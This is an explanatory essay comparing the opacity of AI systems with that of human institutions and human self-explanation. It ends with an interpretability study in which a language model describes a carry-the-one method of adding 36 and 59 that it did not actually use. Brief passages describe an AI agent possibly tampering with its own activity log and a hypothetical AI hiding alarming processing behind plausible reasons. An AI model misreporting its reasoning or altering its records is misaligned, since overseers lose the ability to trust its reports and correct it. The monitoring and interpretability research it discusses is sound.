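# Are AI systems more opaque than human institutions? Understanding decisions as they happen and explaining them afterwards

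## What it means for a decision to be opaque, at the time and afterwards

A decision is opaque to a person who cannot tell how it came about. A minister may not know why her own department rejected an application. An engineer who helped build a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly computing the next word or word fragment, may not know why it gave one answer rather than another. Philosophers of science have discussed opacity in computing since the 1990s, and people have complained about opaque organisations for much longer. As companies and public bodies hand work to AI systems, the two subjects have come to overlap. Are these systems harder to understand than the human institutions whose decisions they now take or shape? If so, does the difficulty last only while a decision is being made, or does it remain afterwards?

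### The auditor argument

The dispute played out briefly in June 2026 on Crooked Timber, a group blog written mostly by academics. The philosopher Eric Schliesser's *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) discusses processes whose steps the responsible person cannot review in time. He argues that governments have lived with such processes for centuries. Following Rousseau, he notes that an executive sets up a bureaucracy because it cannot be everywhere. The bureaucracy helps the executive see the population, but its own workings are hard to see, so the state hires auditors and specialists to watch it and maintains courts whose work includes settling what happened. Schliesser thinks managing ignorance in this way has been a central part of the art of government since the eighteenth century.

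Schliesser thinks language models intensify an old governance problem rather than create a new kind. In his view, they displace steps that somebody could have checked, and organisations then redesign their procedures around the models. His point about investigating disasters goes further. After a disaster, engineers work backwards from the wreckage to the cause. If a language model was part of the process, investigators may establish that its output contributed to the failure but still not be confident which instructions or internal states led to that output. People then learn less from the failure than they otherwise would.

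In the comments, D. S. Battistoli made a sharper distinction, the auditor argument. A sovereign can send an auditor to find out why the bureaucracy produced a certain result. Battistoli grants that informants may lie or forget, but in principle what nobody could know at the time "remains discoverable". No existing auditor could map how a language model produced its outputs, however long the auditor took, and as far as anyone knows, no auditor ever could.

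By contrast, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had already argued that much of the opacity in relying on a language model is like the opacity in relying on a human expert. A patient does not see the steps in a cardiologist's judgement either. Easwaran added that earlier waves of computerisation had made things more transparent and that language models are undoing some of this. Schliesser accepted the comparison with experts but doubted the history. He said that attempts to remove opacity with computers had generally created new opacity, as with databases that almost nobody can now maintain. He also told Battistoli, in reply, that he would not rule out future methods for auditing a model's internal steps.

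Battistoli's own example does not fit the conclusion well. Amazon tried to use past applicants' CVs and later performance to teach software what to look for in new hires, but the software came to mark down CVs that contained terms referring to women. Battistoli gives no source for the details, but if they are right, Amazon's staff did find out that the software behaved this way because the company had favoured men and the data reflected that preference. Reweighting and retraining did not fix the behaviour, and the company gave up the project. The staff still understood quite a lot about the software, even if they did not know how any single CV got its score.

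### Opaque to whom, and when

The term "epistemically opaque" comes from Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), which is about scientific simulations, not AI. The paper proposes that a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t. Which elements are relevant depends on the process and on who is asking. For example, one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to write down.

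Opacity is relative to a person, which answers an objection from one reader of Schliesser's post. The reader did not know how his refrigerator or his mountain bike worked, and asked whether they were opaque too. They are opaque to him, but Schliesser replied that the person who counts is the one responsible. Another commenter pointed out that when a batch of milk spoils, dairy experts can usually trace what went wrong with the pasteurisation. Time matters as much as the person, since a dairy that cannot explain the spoiled batch on Monday may be able to by Friday.

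Humphreys's definition is very easy to meet. Ignorance of one relevant element is enough, so almost any decision that involved several people is opaque to almost everybody, including most of those people. Adam Smith remarked in 1776 that the number of people who contribute to a day-labourer's ordinary comforts "exceeds all computation". We therefore learn very little about how a language model compares with a ministry by showing that the model is epistemically opaque.

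Humphreys also defined a stronger kind of opacity: a process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of the process. He thought most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because the calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. He saw a parallel with collective work, where people divide a task and none of them understands the whole, but held that opacity in computing has very different sources. A defender of the auditor argument could similarly say that the ministry and the model are both opaque, but only the model is essentially opaque.

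That may be right, but the phrase about X's nature leaves open what X could learn with instruments. Unaided human beings cannot see viruses, yet virologists have used instruments to learn a great deal about them. Whether an auditor with suitable instruments faces the same barrier as an auditor with a pencil depends on the instruments. *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) raises a different worry, that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from any limitation of the people involved. If so, better-trained auditors may not help.

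The remedy for opacity also depends on its source. In a 2016 paper on machine-learning algorithms, the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three sources: companies and agencies keep things secret, people lack the expertise to read what is in front of them, and some systems are so large and complicated that even an expert with full access cannot follow them. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an earlier post by Schliesser, identifies the third source with a variant of Humphreys's concept. A court order can break secrecy and an outsider can hire an expert, but neither reduces a system's size or complexity. An auditor with the sovereign's authority already has legal powers and expertise, so the auditor argument has to rest on scale and complexity. Many everyday complaints about AI are instead about records that a company holds and will not show.

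### Two distinctions

Schliesser's worry about surveying the steps in time is different from Battistoli's worry about the auditor. Real-time understanding means grasping why a process is doing what it does soon enough to act on it, so that people can stop a bad decision. Post-hoc explicability means that somebody can establish afterwards what happened and why, so that people can correct the decision, assign blame or prevent the next one. A process can offer either without the other. A pilot in a failing aircraft may have no idea what is wrong, although investigators may know exactly a year later. A foreman may see why the shift is going badly but write nothing down, so his successors have to guess.

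There is also a difference between what people can establish in principle and what they can establish in practice. A decision has in-principle explainability if enough information exists to derive an explanation, however much effort that takes. It has practical comprehensibility if people can understand that explanation with the time and tools they have.

Battistoli's comparison switches between what can be discovered in principle and what can be discovered in practice. It treats the bureaucracy's decision as discoverable in principle, setting aside lies and lost memories as practical problems, but treats the model's output as undiscoverable because no known auditor could do the work. If we ask of both only what is possible in principle, the model is less opaque, provided its developer has kept the input, the model and the settings of the run, because those fix the output. A remark in a corridor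 may leave no trace once the people who heard it have forgotten it. If we ask instead what real investigators can manage, the answer varies from case to case, and the auditor argument needs evidence that Battistoli does not supply.

### A complete record and why it does not explain

Humphreys dismissed appeals to what is possible in principle. One of his opponents had suggested that people could in principle work out everything in a simulation without computers, and Humphreys called this a "philosophical fantasy".

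A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, is a long series of simple calculations. It converts the incoming text into lists of numbers and passes them through successive layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the results. The network then produces a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The parameters come from training rather than from a programmer's choices. During training, a computer compares the network's predictions with real text an enormous number of times, and each time adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

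Take a model with 100 billion parameters, and let it be dense, which means that it uses all of them for every token. Each parameter accounts for roughly one multiplication and one addition, so one token requires about 200 billion operations. Somebody who checked one operation a second, without sleeping, would need 200 billion seconds. A year has about 31.6 million seconds:

200,000,000,000 ÷ 31,600,000 ≈ 6,300 years

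That is for one token. A reply of 400 tokens, about 300 words, would take some two and a half million years.

Dividing the labour makes a model's computation easier to check, but it doesn't explain the decision. During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony organised human computers to produce huge mathematical tables. Each of them had to understand only a single step, as *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* recounts, while a mathematician at the top could survey the whole. A million such clerks, doing 200,000 operations each, could check the token in a little over two days. They could certify that the sums were correct without knowing why the model had written "refused" instead of "approved". Prony's mathematician could oversee the tables because mathematicians had devised the method, whereas the method by which a language model arrives at a word formed in its parameters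 during training, without anyone devising it.

Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on the same difficulty. If a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, the result would be "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise the temperature or the turbulence in it. A list of parameters is in one respect worse, because the parameters behind the refusal are also behind every other answer the model gave that day. The list alone therefore cannot show what made this answer different. An explanation would have to identify, from billions of operations, the few things the output depended on, and describe them in words a person can use. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study models' internal computations, attempt this and have had partial success.

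Some writers hold that information is missing even in principle. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which is mainly about soldiers, argues that a machine-learning system sets part of its own program, and that people may not know which parts came from human instructions and which from patterns in the data. This seems too strong as a claim about what can be known in principle. Even if nobody watched those parts form, a developer who kept the training data and copies of the model from different stages of training still has a great deal of evidence about how they formed, and whether anybody can make sense of it is a practical matter.

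### Four things called "explaining a decision"

Someone who asks why a decision was made may want any of four things. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and she asks for an explanation. She may want a reconstruction of the sequence of events: her application arrived on Monday, an officer ordered a credit report, a colleague countersigned, and the letter went out on Thursday. This may not explain why anyone took those steps. She may want the cause of this particular output, such as a missed payment without which the bank would have lent her the money. She may want the origin of the disposition, meaning the reason this bank, or this model, treats missed payments so severely. That could be losses the bank suffered a decade ago, or the data on which a developer trained the model. Or she may want a justification, meaning the reasons that would make the refusal right, whether or not anyone acted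 on them.

An official can decide on a hunch and write an excellent justification an hour later. A separate debate concerns how often people do this, and whether it is therefore unfair to ask for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

Language models look stranger than older software in how they acquire their dispositions. An operations researcher who commented on Schliesser's post as Jonathan described a gradation in what experts can understand. With a traditional optimisation model, an expert can trace how the inputs combined to give the result. With an ordinary machine-learning model, the expert cannot do this but still knows what question its developers trained it to answer. A language model's developer, by contrast, trains it to predict text, tunes it against measures that outsiders do not see, and sells it to people who use it for other tasks.

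In *Rational Opacity*, published by the United Nations University in May 2026, Tshilidzi Marwala concedes that AI replaces one form of opacity with another, but he thinks the change is for the worse. He argues that people can question a flawed human judgement, appeal against it and, with enough persistence, overturn it, whereas the ability to contest an algorithm that makes millions of decisions a day is "largely illusory". This is a serious complaint, but it is mostly about justification and having someone to demand it from. A tribunal can overturn a refusal because the stated reasons are bad, without ever learning what led the officer to refuse. Likewise, even a perfect causal account of a model's output would not give the applicant a tribunal to appeal to.

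The auditor argument also shifts between these senses. An auditor at the ministry reads files and questions clerks to learn the sequence of events and some of the reasons, while an auditor of the model must map how it produced its outputs. Battistoli says that language models are analogous to "the union of the human mind and brain", and if that is the right analogy, the fair comparison is with the inside of a clerk's head, which no sovereign's auditor has ever mapped. A reasonable reply is that clerks can answer questions and auditors have dealt with clerks all their lives, whereas people have nowhere near the same background familiarity with AI, as another commenter on the post observed. But this reply concerns how far to trust testimony, and the auditor argument began as a claim about what an investigator can discover.

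### Flight recorders

Schliesser compares this with air crashes. Aircraft carry recorders so that investigators can work back from a crash to its cause, and he finds no equivalent for language models. He notes that the recorder is often not enough, and that investigators must also reassemble the recovered parts of the aircraft in a hangar. An inquiry can also be useful without proving a cause. Schliesser quotes his teacher George Smith, a philosopher and specialist in turbine failures, as saying that being unable to rule out a factor can be reason enough to guard against it.

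A recording of an event can fall far short of explaining it. UPS flight 2976 crashed just after take-off in Louisville, Kentucky, in 2025, killing 15 people. The cockpit recording survived, and according to Spokane Public Radio's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026), investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board heard a high ringing on it that began as the aircraft lifted its nose. They could not identify the sound, even after turning it into images of its frequencies.

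When Schliesser claimed that no recorder exists, the claim was already too strong for AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an activity log that holds the prompts, the outside material the model received, its written reasoning and its actions. Software can scan such logs while the agent runs as well as afterwards (*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, 2026), so they can also help people understand decisions as they happen. Six weeks after Schliesser's post, Justin Boitano of the chipmaker Nvidia said in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) that the harness, the software that connects an agent to its tools, "is the flight recorder".

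Somebody has to keep the log, and keep it safe. Some customers have agreements under which the developer retains no data, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* concedes that a full investigation may then be impossible. An agent with access to the computer that stores its log might also alter it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) therefore proposes to store selected records outside the agents' reach, in a form that reveals tampering. ("Black box" here means a recorder, the opposite of its usual sense in writing about AI.)

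Schliesser's other complaint, that no institutions were in sight to use such records, has held up better. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that more than 120 technology organisations published plans in August for a confidential exchange of findings about AI failures, but this is only a proposal and would be voluntary. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that current reporting rules do not reliably lead to independent investigations.

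Like a flight recorder, an agent's log gives the sequence of events in detail but may not show the cause, since the log does not contain the computation inside the model. But an investigator can rerun the same model on the same input with one sentence changed and see whether the failure recurs, which is impossible with a plane crash or a cabinet meeting. She needs the exact version of the model, which its owner may have withdrawn or may refuse to share, and she may need hundreds of repetitions because outputs vary from run to run. Still, these tests provide evidence about the cause of an output, which the auditor argument leaves out.

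No definition could settle whether AI systems or human institutions are more opaque. That depends on particular decisions and what people managed to find out about them. For each decision, we can ask who was able to follow it as it happened, early enough to act. We can also ask whether anyone later established the sequence of events, the cause, or the origin of the disposition behind it, or only a justification. Finally, we can ask which records they relied on, what resources they needed, and what is still unknown.

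## When people explain their own choices: the argument for a single standard and the replies

Suppose a recruiter turns down an applicant and, when she asks why, tells her that she had too little experience. He believes this. The auditor argument relies on people like him, because an investigator who wants to know why an organisation acted as it did will eventually have to ask someone. But psychologists have evidence that people can be sincerely wrong about what led them to a choice. Some philosophers conclude that it is unfair to demand better explanations from an algorithm than we get from the recruiter.

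### Stockings and a job applicant

Much of the debate goes back to the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977). In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, they reviewed earlier research on how people explain their behaviour and added several small experiments. In one, they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people picked the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone said no. Another 378 people chose among four different nightgowns, and they too favoured the one on the right.

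Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging, without noticing it, what would plausibly have caused it, rather than by looking back at how they made it. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may only have considered why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. Such answers will often be right, since plausible causes are often the real ones, but a stranger with the same general beliefs could have given most of them.

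Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested this with a task close to the recruiter's job. Women read a long file on an applicant for a post as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or said she had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then estimated how much each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw a file, guessed how such details would affect somebody's ratings. The researchers measured each detail's actual effect by comparing readers who had been given it with readers who had not.

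The results are correlations, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and the outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, where everybody knows that academic credentials are supposed to count, but the outsiders, who had read nothing, were just as accurate (0.98). On the other three qualities, the readers had almost no idea what had influenced them, and their mistakes resembled the outsiders'. So a recruiter may be right that a weak academic record lowered his opinion of an applicant's intelligence, but a stranger could have guessed most of what he tells her.

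Nisbett and Wilson were more careful than many people who cite them. They conceded that position may have been only one cause among several, so that a person who named something else may have named the more important cause. Some people may have denied the influence of position simply to avoid looking silly. The two psychologists had also picked situations in which they expected people to go wrong, and they did not claim that people could never be accurate. (Their own predictions about what would influence people were mostly wrong as well.)

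### Defending a choice one did not make

The stockings experiment shows that something about the layout influenced the group. It can't show that any particular person was wrong about her own choice, because some people would have taken the right-most pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

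Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 per cent. Including everyone who later claimed to have noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. People with unlimited time to choose did somewhat better, but they still missed most of the swaps.

Participants who missed a swap generally explained a choice they had not made. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had originally picked, so some memory of the real choice could survive the swap. The researchers called the effect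 choice blindness.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the experiment showed participants hadn't simply been too polite to mention what had happened. His group later found the same effect with taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had people sample jams and teas and secretly switched the containers. People detected no more than a third of the switches, and at most half even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit. Other researchers have since used the method. For example, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) applied it to financial choices in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*.

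Johansson and colleagues' experiment shows that a listener can't tell from how sure a speaker sounds whether he is explaining a choice he really made or inventing a reason for one he didn't make. This matters a good deal to anyone who has to judge a recruiter's explanation. The paper also mentions a radical reading of the results, on which people normally invent their reasons and anyone who believes a report to be truthful has to argue for it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a man holding a photograph he rejected has no true reason for having chosen it and can only invent one, while a man explaining a choice he really made may have a true reason.

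### How far the findings reach

Psychologists and philosophers have argued about the stockings study for almost fifty years. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position may not have caused people's choices. People may have examined the pairs in turn from left to right and favoured whichever they saw last. If so, they were right to deny that position had mattered, because they were responding to the order in which they saw the pairs. But anyone who explained their choice by saying that the right-most pair had a finer knit was still wrong about the stockings.

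*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more philosophical objection. It argues that introspection is supposed to acquaint us with our own deciding, whereas the sceptics fault it for failing to reveal what caused the deciding. Somebody may know that she compared four pairs of stockings and chose the one that felt softest, without knowing why it felt softest. That seems right, and it makes the stockings example a poor argument against introspection as such. It does little to help the rejected applicant, though. If the recruiter found her "unconvincing" because of her accent, he can describe his impression accurately and still leave out what she most wants to know.

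Psychologists also disagree about how common unconscious influences are. Newell and Shanks think that researchers have exaggerated them, often because they measured people's awareness badly. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept much of this criticism of the measurements but reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several respects, such as rental homes, and then described how they believed they had chosen. The researchers used computer models to infer from the choices how each person had decided, and compared the results with the person's own description. They take the findings as evidence that people can introspect on how they choose, contrary to the common view.

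Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper also discusses when people explain their choices accurately. Earlier researchers had asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how much weight they gave to various pieces of information, then calculated the actual weights from a series of their judgements. The stated weights differed seriously from the calculated ones, but nearly all the studies found at least some correspondence. Nisbett and Wilson thought people would be reasonably accurate in professions that specify what should count and correct members who depart from it, such as university admissions. A judge applying a sentencing guideline is probably in a similar position. We can't infer from any of these experiments how often judges or recruiters misstate their reasons, or that stated reasons are always false.

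### The feeling of understanding a human decider

The recruiter's decision seems less mysterious than a computer program's, even though his reasons are so uncertain. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) describes online experiments in which Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner investigated why. Participants read that either a human expert or an algorithm would assess a defendant's risk of reoffending, look for disease in an MRI scan, or choose whom to hire from a video interview. In all three situations, those who read about the expert thought they understood the process better.

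Another group had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would do it before rating their understanding. Psychologists use this task because people tend to discover, while explaining something, that they understand it less well than they thought. Ratings fell for both but fell further for the human expert, and in some cases the gap between the two disappeared.

Bonezzi and colleagues think we project our own way of deciding onto other people. When they told participants that even non-experts find it easy to judge the risk of reoffending, participants felt they understood the human expert better, but not the algorithm. When they asked participants to think about how they differed from a radiologist, participants felt they understood the radiologist less. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge had reported a similar illusion about medical decisions in 2021 and linked it to people's reluctance to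 use medical AI.

These experiments measure how well people feel they understand a decision. They help to explain why stricter rules for algorithms seem natural, but they can't show that experts are as hard to understand as algorithms. That would require testing how well people can predict or explain what each does. Bonezzi and colleagues also argue that it may harm society to hold accurate algorithms to stricter standards than less accurate people. Young replies that a sceptical public would first want to see evidence that algorithms are more accurate in hiring, health care and punishment.

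### The argument for a single standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use the psychological evidence to argue that regulators risk asking too much of algorithms. The double-standard argument, as this reasoning has come to be known, runs roughly as follows:

1. Human decision-making is opaque, and the reasons people give for their decisions often fail to match the real causes.
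2. We nevertheless accept explanations from people in terms of what they believed and what they wanted.
3. Algorithms are, or could easily become, transparent in the same way and to the same degree.
4. We should therefore not require more transparency of algorithms than of people.

The argument then borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means explaining something's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it. People do this with chess computers ("it wants to get its queen out early") as readily as with each other. We don't ask recruiters to explain their decisions by describing their neurons, and Zerilli and colleagues think we should likewise prefer explanations of algorithms that give reasons over ones that describe a program's "architectural innards".

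Some programs produce such explanations. One, called LIME, makes small changes to the input of a complicated model and records how the output changes. It then fits a much simpler model to the results and lists the factors that mattered most. For a medical system's diagnosis of flu, it might list sneezing, headache and no fatigue, much as a doctor would. LIME has a weakness similar to the recruiter's, because the simple model is only an approximation and may include a factor that the complicated model did not use.

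The opening premise has good support if it means that people are often wrong about why they did something. Zerilli and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that human decisions are not more transparent than algorithmic ones. The philosopher Uwe Peters points out that even if people are often mistaken, some human decisions could still be more transparent than an algorithm's, and the research on trained professionals suggests that some are fairly transparent.

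Zerilli and colleagues say that we want actions justified, and that justifications should be given in terms of reasons. But a recruiter can justify a refusal by citing inexperience even if heefused because of the applicant's accent. If we want only a justification, the experiments on stockings and faces hardly matter, since a good reason is still good when it played no part in the decision. If we want the cause, the experiments matter because they show that people often fail to give it, which may be a reason to expect more of people instead of less of machines. A defender of the single standard can reply that we have never managed to get more from people and have arranged our institutions accordingly. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure questions whether AI should be compared with individual minds at all, since courts and agencies have procedures for giving public reasons.

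### When something breaks

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh accept that explanations in terms of beliefs and goals are often adequate, but argue that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. The clearer one is a malfunction. They argue that when a technical detail makes an artefact go wrong, we cannot understand what it did without an explanation of its design.

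Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, for example, crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. We could say that the software believed the aircraft was about to stall and wanted to prevent it. This explanation is sound as an account of beliefs and goals, but an engineer who had only that would not know what to repair.

One fairly good reply in defense of the single standard is that we also look past people's reasons when we suspect that something has broken. If a pilot collapses at the controls, investigators examine his medical records rather than his intentions. So we could apply one rule to both people and algorithms, accepting their reasons while they work properly and looking inside when they don't. In practice, this rule would still demand more of algorithms, because engineers can inspect and alter a program in ways that doctors can't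 with a brain. Before anything goes wrong, regulators would also have to require companies to keep the records that such inspections need.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also connect the higher standard with the social problems that automated decisions bring. Among other studies, they cite one by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. Its designers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Saying that a patient got a low priority because the algorithm expected her to need little care would have sounded reasonable without revealing this error.

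The defender can reply that a human manager might make the same mistake, and that an explanation in terms of beliefs, "I went by past spending", reveals it at once. That is true, but somebody has to know that the algorithm went by past spending. Its designers set it up that way, and an explanation that treats the algorithm as a reasoner with goals may leave this out.

In a footnote, Günther and Kasirzadeh mention but don't develop another possible reason for a double standard: people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy. If that is part of why we don't press the recruiter further, then our acceptance of his explanation shows restraint. It doesn't show that we find the explanation good enough, which the double-standard argument requires.

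### Do stated reasons bind the person who gives them?

Peters's main reply is that stating a reason is partly a commitment, which other people enforce and the speaker then tries to live up to. Suppose the recruiter says that he rejected the applicant for lack of experience, and an hour later hires somebody with even less. His colleagues will call him inconsistent rather than just revise their theory of how he decides, which Peters takes as evidence of such a commitment. A reason that was false when the recruiter gave it can therefore help determine his later decisions.

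Peters finds some support in the research on choice blindness. In follow-up studies, when participants chose again between the same two faces, they tended to pick the face they had just defended choosing, even though they had originally rejected it. In another study, researchers asked people to rate a policy statement and then misled some of them into thinking they had endorsed the opposite view. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for that view. A week later their attitudes were still different, especially among those who had given reasons.

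An explanation program like LIME, by contrast, observes the system that makes the decisions without changing it. Peters imagines a system that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. The explanation program reports that the system relies on age, when it actually relies on ethnicity, which is correlated with age in the records. Unless a programmer notices, the explanation will remain wrong. Peters also warns that the human-sounding explanations Zerilli and colleagues recommend may lead people to assume that an AI system will stick to the reasons it gives, as a person would, and to trust it more than they should.

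The defender's best answer is that a commitment about future decisions does nothing for an applicant the recruiter has already rejected. Peters himself says that people can't change the past cause of a decision by committing to a reason. In that respect, Peters's reply bears on how well we can predict people, not on post-hoc explicability. A commitment also doesn't remove the original cause. The recruiter may now apply his rule about experience strictly and still mark people down for their accents, using the rule as a better excuse than he had before.

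It is also unclear how strongly the reasons people state constrain their later decisions. People are seldom accused of inconsistency, and Peters infers from this that they mostly keep to their stated reasons. But an applicant usually sees only her own rejection letter and has nothing to compare it with. Peters also acknowledges that he knows of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

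Peters's contrast also depends on the technology. There is a real difference between a recruiter and a program like LIME, which comments on another system's decisions from outside, but engineers can narrow it. A company could test whether its system acts on the reasons it reports, and retrain the system when it doesn't. When a language model writes down reasons, they become part of the text from which it computes its next words, so they can influence what it does later in the same conversation. They don't affect a new conversation unless somebody carries them over, and fear of embarrassment can't keep the model consistent with them.

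### Is what is good enough for people good enough for AI?

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, doesn't dispute that algorithms are as transparent as people, but he denies that it follows that they are transparent enough. On Hill's view, we tolerate the recruiter's opacity because we have a fair idea of what the hidden part of his thinking might lead him to do. The recruiter may be lazy, or prejudiced in familiar ways, but he won't do anything outlandish.

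Hill begins with an extreme example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's AI that turns the universe into paper clips because this satisfies its instructions. No human would choose that, however opaque their reasoning. If the AI could also give plausible reasons afterwards, it would only be more worrying, because those reasons would hide the parts of its processing that ought to alarm us. Hill applies the objection to less extreme cases too, such as discrimination. Human prejudice is at least predictable, whereas an algorithm may disadvantage people in new ways and hide it in new ways. In general, he argues, the opaque processes in humans evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, while those in AI systems change quickly and differ between systems.

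Zerilli and colleagues had anticipated the point about discrimination, arguing that bias is not unique to AI and that compulsory software updates and maintenance could do for algorithms what compulsory further training does for professionals. Hill considers this a powerful answer if machines are biased in the same ways as people, but thinks it fails if their biases take new forms.

A defender could also say that Hill has made a case for safety rather than transparency. We can check a hiring algorithm for strange behaviour by running it on a hundred thousand applications, which nobody could do with a recruiter. Such testing is valuable, but it covers only the situations the testers thought to include, and Hill's worry is about behaviour nobody thought of. Looking inside the system is one of the few ways to find such behaviour before it happens.

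The claim that human opacity is uniform seems the weakest part of Hill's case. Two recruiters in the same office may have quite different prejudices, while researchers can study a single model whose same version is used in a thousand offices. Hill allows that there might be no relevant difference left if there were only one kind of AI, and people had watched it for a long time and found it as predictable as a human being. His argument therefore supports a higher standard for unfamiliar systems in particular, and a credit-scoring formula that a bank has used for thirty years might not need one.

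Even so, Hill is right about the logic. How much transparency is enough depends on what could go wrong without it, and showing that two deciders are equally hard to understand doesn't settle that. The double-standard argument is still useful against anyone who thinks that algorithms must give perfect explanations because people do, since people plainly don't.

### What an auditor can learn from the recruiter

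Battistoli's auditor could send for the recruiter and question him. Battistoli allowed that informants may lie or forget, but the experiments show that a witness can also remember the day well, want to help, and still be wrong. Such a witness is in some ways harder to deal with than a liar, who knows something that patient questioning may draw out. A recruiter who never noticed the effect of an accent cannot report it. Delay makes matters worse. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to grow more stereotyped over time, and auditors tend to arrive months after a decision, whereas most of the participants explained themselves within minutes.

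The interview is still useful. Nisbett and Wilson stressed that people know a great deal about themselves that no observer knows, such as what they were attending to, what they felt and what they planned. The recruiter can tell the auditor that he read the file late on a Friday, skipped the references and was under orders to fill the post by Monday. These details help the auditor reconstruct what happened and may suggest causes to investigate, but the auditor shouldn't take the recruiter's word for which of them led to his decision.

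A bureaucracy also has rules, and people explain rule-bound decisions best. This favours Battistoli. But if Nisbett and Wilson are right, officials explain such decisions well because they know the rules, which the auditor can read herself.

To find causes that nobody mentions, the auditor would do better to copy the researchers who studied the stockbrokers. She could use several hundred of the recruiter's past decisions to calculate how much weight he gave to experience, schooling or home address, regardless of what he believes. She could examine a hiring algorithm the same way, and could also resubmit the rejected application with one detail changed. That test would be less reliable on the recruiter, because he would remember the application and has already defended his decision to her. She may be able to show that he generally marks down applicants from a certain part of town, but not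 whether that is why he rejected this one.

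## When a language model explains its own answer

An auditor can question a language model as easily as they can question a recruiter, and the model will answer immediately in good prose. Researchers can then compare its explanation with the computation it is supposed to describe, which nobody can do with a recruiter. The clearest comparison so far involves a simple arithmetic problem.

### Adding 36 and 59

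Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, their employer. They asked it for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. Schools teach this method, but the model had not used it.

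Since the model wrote no working before "95", the whole calculation took place inside the network. The researchers traced it roughly as follows:

1. The network represents each number in more than one way. For example, it represents 59 both as a number somewhere near 60 and as a number ending in 9.
2. One pathway uses only the approximate sizes. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrives at a sum near 92.
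3. Another pathway, running at the same time, uses only the last digits. It works like an entry in a memorised addition table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
4. Later layers combine the two results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Nothing in the traced pathways corresponds to carrying a 1. The researchers first traced the sum on its own, then checked that the model used the same pathways when it answered in conversation.

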